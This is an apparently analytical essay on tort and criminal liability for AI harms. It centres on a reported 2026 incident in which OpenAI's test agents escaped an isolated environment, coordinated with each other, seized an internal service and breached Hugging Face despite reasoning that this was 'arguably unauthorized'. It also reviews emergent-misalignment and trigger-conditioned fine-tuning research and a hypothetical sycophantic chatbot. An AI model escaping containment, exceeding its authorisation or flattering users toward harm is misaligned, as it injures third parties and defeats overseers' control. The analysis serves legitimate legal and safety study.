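A plaintiff could still argue that the developer was negligent in publishing the model, because it should have tested what the model could do without its safeguards, left dangerous material out of the training data, or kept the weights private. She would have to weigh that against the benefits of open release, which lets researchers inspect a model and lets people use it without sending their private data to a company. She would also have to show that the criminal could not have used a different open model. A business that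 hosts an open-weight model for customers can monitor them and close accounts, so a victim may have a claim against it, but nobody else can refuse a request when the criminal runs the model on his own computer.

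## Who is liable when an AI agent does something nobody asked for?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company gave several models very hard cybersecurity tasks. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full abilities, and meant to keep them in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

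About 700 agents took part, according to a lawsuit California later filed. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents also downloaded four of the platform's private code repositories. There are no known physical injuries.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates what its staff knew:

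- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 5 another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on July 7.
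- On July 19 an alert prompted the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

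### Who sues when the victim doesn't?

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its head, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that it would not take legal action at that time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that he still wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026) and knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*,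 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. Under the computer crime law, only the owner or lessee of the affected system or data can bring a civil claim, and LASST is neither. A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law instead, but only after losing money or property. The state's supreme court made that easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it accepted the cost of staff time spent countering a practice that threatened the organisation's mission as such a loss.

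Four other nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under that law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies let agents act without human control. The incidents it lists include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

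A state attorney general, however, can enforce the same law without having lost anything. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the suit.

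California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to change how it tests its models and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands matter more. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

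Other officials are still gathering facts. In August Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of Montana and Florida have also opened inquiries (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, 2026).

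### The gap in intent

Prosecutors would probably have a straightforward case against a person who did what these agents did. The federal hacking statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and California's covers those who do so "knowingly and without permission". Both require a guilty mind, which is hard to find in these cases.

The agents produced text that looks like evidence of a guilty mind. OpenAI's account quotes the reasoning of an agent that described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued with it. From a human employee, that would be close to a confession, but a model is not a legal person, so the law has nobody to attribute the thought to. It is also unclear what the text proves. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved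 somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI is a legal person, but no one has shown that anybody there knew about the attack while it was happening. Some employees knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, but that doesn't show they knew in July that agents were inside Hugging Face. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. That approach would probably not be enough here, because no employee has been shown to have known about the attack. LASST's better argument is that OpenAI knowingly *caused* the access by restarting the tests after two alerts, but a court may call that recklessness rather than knowledge.

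LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't avoid liability simply by blaming the agents, but LASST still has to prove its claim, including that OpenAI had knowledge if the claim requires it. As Yao observes, the law also leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

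Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He recommended strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

### Negligence in testing and containment

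A negligence claim avoids the problem of intent, since a company can be careless without meaning harm. The evidence of carelessness is also unusually good, and most of it comes from OpenAI. By July 5 the company knew that agents under test had taken control of an internal service, and it restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. It had a reason to remove safeguards from the models it was measuring, but removing them made it more important to monitor the models from outside.

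Hugging Face could complain about the training as well as the testing. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. The difficulty of the test tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

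OpenAI's best answer is that it blocked the flaws it knew about in early July, and the agents then found another that even the software's maker didn't know about. It can also argue that nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A jury might accept this after a single escape, but it would be harder to accept after several in six weeks. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which seems right if that means only that agents under test would get out and reach somebody else's computers.

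Other victims may have much less evidence, because their defendants may publish nothing. Like Ramakrishnan, Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, would sometimes let courts infer fault from the event itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm.

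The weak point of a negligence claim is damage. If Hugging Face lost only money, such as the cost of its investigation, the rule against recovering pure economic loss may defeat the claim. California's supreme court applied that rule strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where local businesses could not recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses because the agents entered its systems. If they corrupted its servers or files, it could claim for property damage. But copying a dataset leaves the original intact, and courts disagree about whether copying counts as property damage.

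### Is testing a hacking model like blasting rock?

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes extending the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to advanced models. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, compares them to the dynamite used in tunnelling, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful everyone is. The models are getting better at breaking into computers, and their guardrails will always be imperfect. He would let a victim collect the whole award from either the company hosting the model or the one using it, and judges and juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in cutting-edge research.

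This rule fits a model under test better than a released chatbot, because the developer still has the dangerous thing in its possession. The rule grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to risks of physical injury or property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. He hopes they will extend it, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers and delayed emergency treatment would be a much better test case than the one at Hugging Face.

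A second obstacle, which Porcaro does not discuss, is that the rule is for dangers that remain when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the company that had shipped it. Careful handling could have prevented the leak, so the court saw no reason to think negligence law was inadequate. If, as OpenAI says, its ordinary guardrails would have caught the agents, then reasonable care could have prevented this incident too. Stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless would therefore weaken the argument that strict liability is needed.

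### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. LASST appeals to a similar idea when it argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, and a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it.

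If a court extended the employer's rule to software, the agent's disobedience alone would not excuse OpenAI. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded it. Nobody had told him to, and the Coast Guard gained nothing from it. The court still held the government liable, because damage by sailors coming back from shore leave was a characteristic risk of running a ship. OpenAI's own account shows that cheating on tests is likewise a characteristic risk of training agents with rewards.

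Under the employer's rule, an employer is not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. This limit would work badly for AI. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. A court that applied the limit literally would excuse OpenAI for the agents it had lost the most control over. The victim also could not sue the agent, whereas the victim of a human employee's frolic can sue the employee.

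Employer-style liability also requires an underlying wrong, so the problem of intent returns in a hacking case. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes to solve this by treating whatever an AI does as the act of the company deploying it. If the law required intent, a court would look for it in the AI, even if nobody at the company had any. The AI's reasoning text would then become central evidence, and developers would have a strong incentive to keep less of it or to train models to write less incriminating reasoning. That would be bad, because reading this text is one of the main ways developers catch misbehaviour.

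### Can a model that nobody sold be a defective product?

Product liability is the worst fit for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but the tested version lacked the cyber safeguards that OpenAI adds to its deployed products. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes a similar gap in Europe, where the reporting rules may not cover the research model.

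The legal position changes once a company sells an agent to the public. An agent that can spend money or delete files without asking has an obvious alternative design, which is to make it ask first. Bystanders as well as users can bring product claims. But product liability generally doesn't cover pure economic loss either, and much of the damage agents do is likely to be financial.

### Yao's framework and the Davos sponsorship

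In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

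Yao uses this case to show how courts could sort harms by how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. If the user controls each step, the AI is a pure tool, and the ordinary law on defects and warnings applies. In joint planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. In autonomous drift, the system pursues a goal the user neither gave it nor saw.

A court would use the interaction log to determine whether the user set an overall goal and whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as making an irreversible or legally binding commitment, without asking for confirmation.

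Although nobody had authorised the expense, Yao classifies the case as joint planning because Heyneman set a goal and a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into Davos. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. Such a person is usually not liable for how the contractor does the job. Responsibility would shift towards the developer or deployer if it had supplied an agent that could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend.

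That division is sensible, but the comparison with contractors does little to justify it. Because an AI agent can't pay for its own mistakes as a human contractor does, Yao needs another reason to hold the developer liable. He relies on the missing safeguard, which is ordinary negligence or design defect. Heyneman's loss is also purely economic, so he might recover nothing under American tort law on either claim. He probably has better arguments in contract law, either that he never agreed to the sponsorship or that the company selling the agent had promised something safer.

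Yao adapts the idea of a frolic to autonomous drift. When an agent drifts, the user is no longer responsible, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a design that let the agent stray without checking. This avoids the perverse result of the employer's rule, because the developer is more likely to be liable the further the agent strays.

Under Yao's test, most of the Hugging Face attack would count as joint planning by unauthorised means, because OpenAI set the goal of solving the tasks and a chain of steps connects that goal to the break-in. Only the agents that had abandoned their own tasks to work on the group's would clearly count as drifting. The classification matters little in this case because OpenAI was both developer and user, but it would matter a great deal if a customer's agent had done the same thing.

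The framework depends on good logs, and the developer or deployer usually controls them. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them. He would also require developers to build in confirmation before high-risk steps, clear signs of uncertainty and regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.

### Two proposals in Congress

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Before the bill was introduced, Hawley said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

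Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It is easier to prove than knowledge of a particular attack, so the bill could cover many of the cases that current law misses because it requires intent. Evidence such as OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 would become important. But in civil claims, recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Victims would gain mainly if the bill let them recover financial losses that negligence law excludes.

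The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further in one respect by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would cover Hugging Face as a third party, but apparently not Heyneman, because he was the agent's user. The distinction makes sense because a user, unlike a stranger, can choose an agent, limit its permissions and bargain over the terms.

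Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains legally unsettled, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### Does the word "rogue" protect the company?

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from decisions that people made, and that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it". They describe the incident as 64 days of operational failures, from the first sighting in May to July 29, when OpenAI found the last running copy of the research model. They see no evidence that the company could not have controlled its agents.

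For this incident, they are largely right. A plaintiff has a stronger case by starting with the alerts, which make it sound as if the defendant kept running a system despite warnings. Spending the trial on the agents' strange behaviour makes the attack sound unforeseeable. AB 316 also pushes courts to focus on the defendant's conduct.

But management's decisions will not always explain the harm. Even if a developer contains and monitors an agent as well as anyone knows how, the agent could still do damage that nobody authorised. The victim could then win compensation only under a rule based on what the agent did, because there would be no bad decision to identify. Investigators also have to study a model's behaviour to judge management's decisions. That kind of study produced some of the best evidence against OpenAI, the finding that training had reinforced the agents' probing.

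OpenAI's argument that every major lab faces the same challenge is a weaker defence than it sounds. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost two barges in a storm that their crews would have been warned about if they had had working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If every lab knows that its agents sometimes escape, each also has reason to expect it to happen again.

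## Can courts tell these failures apart and divide the blame?

Suppose Daniel, a retired electrician with high blood pressure, asks a chatbot about a herbal tea he brews. The chatbot wrongly tells him that the tea works as well as his tablets. When he mentions that his doctor disagrees, it replies that he knows his own body better than any doctor and may have made a real discovery. Over the next three weeks, it helps him plan a tea business. When he hesitates to invest his $80,000 savings, it urges him to trust himself. He stops taking his tablets and persuades his sister, who has the same condition, to stop taking hers. Both have strokes, and the business fails.

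### One conversation, several labels

The claim about the tea is a false output, and the flattery and urging look like manipulation. The company could also describe the case as a man ignoring his doctor and giving his sister dangerous advice. All of these descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them affects who gets paid.

If Daniel's lawyers treat the case as false output, their natural claim is negligent misrepresentation. They can point to one sentence and show it is wrong. His sister can sue too, although she never used the chatbot, just as the student in *Randi W.* could sue over letters she had never read. The company will argue that it warned users about errors and that nobody should trust a chatbot over a doctor. If the lawyers add a product claim, the company will cite *Winter*, the mushroom book case.

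If they treat it as manipulation, they challenge the model's design, such as training that rewarded agreement. They can then use *Garcia* to argue product liability, where California's burden of proof favours them. The company also has a weaker argument that Daniel's reliance was unreasonable, because it built the chatbot to win his trust. Causation is harder to prove, because no single reply caused the harm and Daniel was keen on his tea from the start. But if internal records show that the company knew about the flattery and released the model anyway, a jury might add punitive damages, which an isolated error would rarely justify.

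Daniel would have difficulty recovering the $80,000 under either label. His stroke did not cause that loss, so courts would probably treat it as purely economic. His best chance may be a consumer protection claim, which would require him to prove a deceptive statement or practice.

American procedure lets plaintiffs plead several claims at once, even inconsistent ones, as Scott Winters and Bowen Wan's parents have done, so they don't have to choose a label at the start. The labels start to matter when a judge decides which claims can go to a jury and what questions the jurors must answer. Until then, each side has reason to quote the conversation selectively. Daniel's lawyers will quote weeks of praise, and the company will quote one sentence and the disclaimer below it. If different companies trained the model and ran the chatbot, the deployer will blame the model's built-in tendencies and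 the developer will blame the deployer's instructions. Parties could manoeuvre in similar ways under Yao's framework for AI agents, because its categories depend on how the court describes the user's goal.

A court can handle much of this by asking the jury separate questions about the false statement and the design, and by awarding damages only once for each injury. This works less well if the same training mistake caused both failures.

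### When bad advice in training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that different failures can share a cause. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

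Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 prompts, counting responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Correct advice did not have this effect, but wrong advice in every field produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which a company checking its data is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

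The effect can be large. Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports, and reached a rate of 40% in a fairly small model whose answers remained 99% coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate in a version of Meta's Llama from 0% to 40.7%.

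Researchers disagree about why this happens. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from the text it is first trained on. In their view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Their evidence is a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

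Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data inside the model before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format also mattered. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they kept the content but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice.

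A court doesn't have to settle this dispute, but plaintiffs may prefer Li and colleagues' account. If a company can measure in advance which questions its training data will affect, it will have a harder time arguing that the harmful answers were unforeseeable.

Under both accounts, narrow training on bad advice can produce broadly antisocial behaviour, so two types of failure may share one cause. If someone had fine-tuned Daniel's chatbot on careless health advice, that dataset might explain both the false claim about the tea and the reckless urging. If so, his lawyers would have to prove only one act of carelessness. They could also try to use complaints from people who suffered a different type of failure. American courts usually admit evidence of other accidents only if they were substantially similar, and the lawyers could reasonably argue that a shared cause in training meets that test.

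The failure types are still worth separating, because different training data produces different failures. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on flawed code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including hallucination, sycophancy and deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that had scored the same on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour. A jury could therefore learn little from an overall misalignment score about whether a model was prone to the failure that hurt the plaintiff.

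### Does this happen in real products?

There is no public evidence that emergent misalignment caused any of the injuries at issue in current lawsuits. OpenAI traced the sycophancy in one version of GPT-4o to its reward signals, not to bad advice in the training data. The experiments on emergent misalignment are also artificial, since the researchers deliberately filled their datasets with wrong answers.

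Mixing ordinary data into the harmful training data weakens the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models on an even mix of harmful advice and normal chat, and only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%. Wang and colleagues began to see the effect when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested barely changed overall, but one became much more deceptive, and the other may have changed little only because the fine-tuning method left parts of most of its layers untouched.

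The risk seems most relevant to companies that adapt a model with their own data. A business that trains a support chatbot on years of unchecked staff replies might easily include many wrong answers. If the chatbot misbehaves, the business may wrongly believe it has fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 correct code samples almost eliminated misalignment on their test. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that such repairs can hide the problem.

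Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions, but when told to format its answers like computer code, 22.3% were harmful. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered safely when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even after further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples, some models remained misaligned when the prompt resembled the original bad data.

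### What the evidence can prove

The conversation log is the best evidence of what happened to the user. It shows what Daniel disclosed, which warnings he saw and whether the flattery came before or after he stopped taking his tablets, but not why the model answered as it did. The deployer holds the full record. A user may have a copy of the conversation, but it usually leaves out the deployer's hidden instructions to the model.

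Training records, including the data, the reward signals and staff discussions of known problems, can show why the model behaved as it did and whether anyone was careless. The developer or the company that fine-tuned the model holds these records. Even if a plaintiff obtains them, a bad dataset proves only that the company took a risk. An expert still has to show that the data affected the answers Daniel received, ideally by comparing the model with a version trained without that data.

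Companies will rely on test results to show that their models were safe. The fishing-trip experiment is a good reason to be sceptical, because a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence of how a model behaves in a conversation that contains an unusual cue. A better test would use the plaintiff's conversation and many close variants of it.

Either side may lose or delete evidence. In American federal courts, a party must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell jurors to assume that the contents were unfavourable. Routine deletion before anyone complains usually carries no such penalty, so a company that keeps logs for only 30 days may lawfully have none to hand over. Deletion can also hurt the company by removing evidence of its precautions. Jorge Monroy, a trial consultant,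 warns that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards, and in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* he advises companies to document how they control risks.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that in many cases no amount of evidence will let a court reliably separate a user's contribution from a modern AI system's, because each adapts to the other. They want tort law to stop trying and use strict liability or no-fault compensation in particular industries. They have a point about Daniel's enthusiasm, which he and the chatbot built up together. But a negligence case doesn't require a court to trace every idea to its source. The jury can divide responsibility roughly, as juries already do when two careless drivers collide.

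### How mock jurors divided the blame

Jurors may divide responsibility badly if they blame a machine that can't pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 199 Americans recruited online. After learning a simplified legal definition of fault, each participant read about two of four invented accidents, in which the victim lost $100,000, and divided the fault in three phases.

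In the first phase, participants could divide the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company that built and ran the AI, and the AI itself. The table shows the split between human and corporate fault that the researchers intended, and how often participants gave the AI any blame.

| Accident | Intended fault: victim / company / user | Answers that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fan clones an influencer's voice and posts the recordings; a scammer uses one to fake her kidnapping | 20 / 0 / 80 | 15.6% |
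| A man with kidney disease follows a safe AI diet and a friend's harmful advice to fast | 50 / 0 / 50 | 9.5% |
| An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel, and the AI later reveals parts of it to strangers | 10 / 45 / 45 | 39.6% |
| An AI agent fixing a restaurant's website deletes a neighbouring shop's data from a shared server | 50 / 25 / 25 | 37.1% |

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one accident. They did so mostly where the company had also contributed to the harm, so they may have been blaming the AI as a stand-in for its maker. Some clearly were not, such as the participant who assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the shop's data and none to its maker, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Participants' answers had little to do with how human-like they found the AI systems they used in daily life.

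In the second phase, the researchers told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had given identical answers about the leaked novel: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the author to 25% and the editor to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. Under comparative fault, that last change would lower the author's maximum recovery from $90,000 to $75,000.

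If the company should take on all of the AI's blame, then 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI misplaced some of it. That blame went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If everyone's share should instead rise in proportion, the figure is only 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors turn against victims and users, because the higher one also counts people who left the parties' relative shares unchanged. Neither figure measures how much blame moved.

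The third phase tested rules with sharp thresholds. In some states, a victim who bears half the fault gets nothing, so the shop owner could recover $51,000 if he were 49% at fault and nothing at 50%. In a few states, any fault bars the claim. Joint and several liability also has a threshold. In some states it applies to a defendant with any fault, and in others only to one with most of the fault. The researchers taught two-thirds of the participants one of these rules and gave everyone a live calculator that showed the dollar result of the percentages they assigned.

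Few people changed their findings to get around a threshold. Only 3.9% of the answers under these rules moved across one, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. Together, the four rules made a result favouring the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, but no single rule had a clear effect. Participants who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share of the blame for the leaked novel from 10% to exactly 51%, after assuming, with no basis in the account, that the company had told the editor his upload would be safe. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share of the blame above 50% in states where that bars the claim.

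They propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and contributes to an accidental harm that cannot be divided into separate injuries. If jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with no money, the victim could collect the user's share from the company. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some environmental harms. The proposal would not help where the blame moves to the victim, as in the 23 answers above. It also would not help where the company bears no fault, which is fair in the diet case. They accept that their proposal could burden small AI companies.

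The experiment supports the proposal only moderately. No comparison group answered the second-phase question with the AI still available, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. The researchers infer that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay, but the result for joint and several liability was also compatible with an increase of 7.5 percentage points. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they read one-paragraph accounts without hearing lawyers or deliberating together. None of the accident victims was the person using the AI, so the study doesn't show how jurors would treat Daniel. His sister's position is closer to that of the man with kidney disease, whom participants gave an average of 64% of the blame.

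### Dividing the loss between companies

The experiment also treated the developer and deployer as one company. Nguyen and colleagues consider the division of blame between two separate companies largely a matter for contracts. Contracts between the companies often determine who finally bears the loss, but they do not limit what a victim can claim.

Suppose a wellness company fine-tuned a general-purpose model on its own health articles and supplied the chatbot to a tea shop, and Daniel used it on the shop's website. His sister wins $1 million. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to Daniel, 10% to the model's developer, 50% to the wellness company and 20% to the shop. If the wellness company agreed to indemnify the shop, meaning to cover its losses, the shop can reclaim its $200,000 unless the wellness company is bankrupt. Many states enforce an indemnity for a party's own carelessness only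 if the contract clearly says it applies to that. The sister can still collect from the shop because she never signed the contract.

European law may treat the wellness company as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the European Union's revised product liability directive. They would judge whether a modification is substantial by the computing power it used and whether it created or increased a risk. They consider every answer from a modified model a joint product of the developer and the company that customised it. They think the developer should test the general model and the customiser should test the adapted one in its intended setting.

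They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If the original behaves well under standard test conditions, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. The developer would then generally not be liable, unless it had, for example, failed to warn about known limitations. Keeping a copy is a good idea, but standard tests can miss a fault in the original. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed standard tests but failed when the prompt contained the right cue, so experts should also test the original on Daniel's actual conversation.

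Even if the original model passes that test, its developer may still be liable. Domingues and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on the same 13 datasets. The most susceptible model had moved more than halfway to the worst possible score, while the least susceptible had hardly moved. The wellness company could cite that gap as evidence that a more robust design was feasible. The developer would reply that the models differ in many other ways, and that checking the health articles was the wellness company's job.

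Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* limits what contracts can do in one area, automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's existing antidiscrimination law, the court divides the blame between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act creates no new right for individuals to sue.

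The act also voids any contract term that indemnifies a developer or deployer for its own discrimination, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully screens out older applicants, and a court puts 70% of the fault on its developer and 30% on the employer. The developer can't use its standard terms to pass its 70% on to the employer. This keeps that cost with the company that can fix the tool, but it also means a small employer can't pay the developer to cover the employer's 30%. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says companies need to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. Developers and deployers must each keep compliance records for three years, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so both should have evidence if they dispute their shares of the blame.

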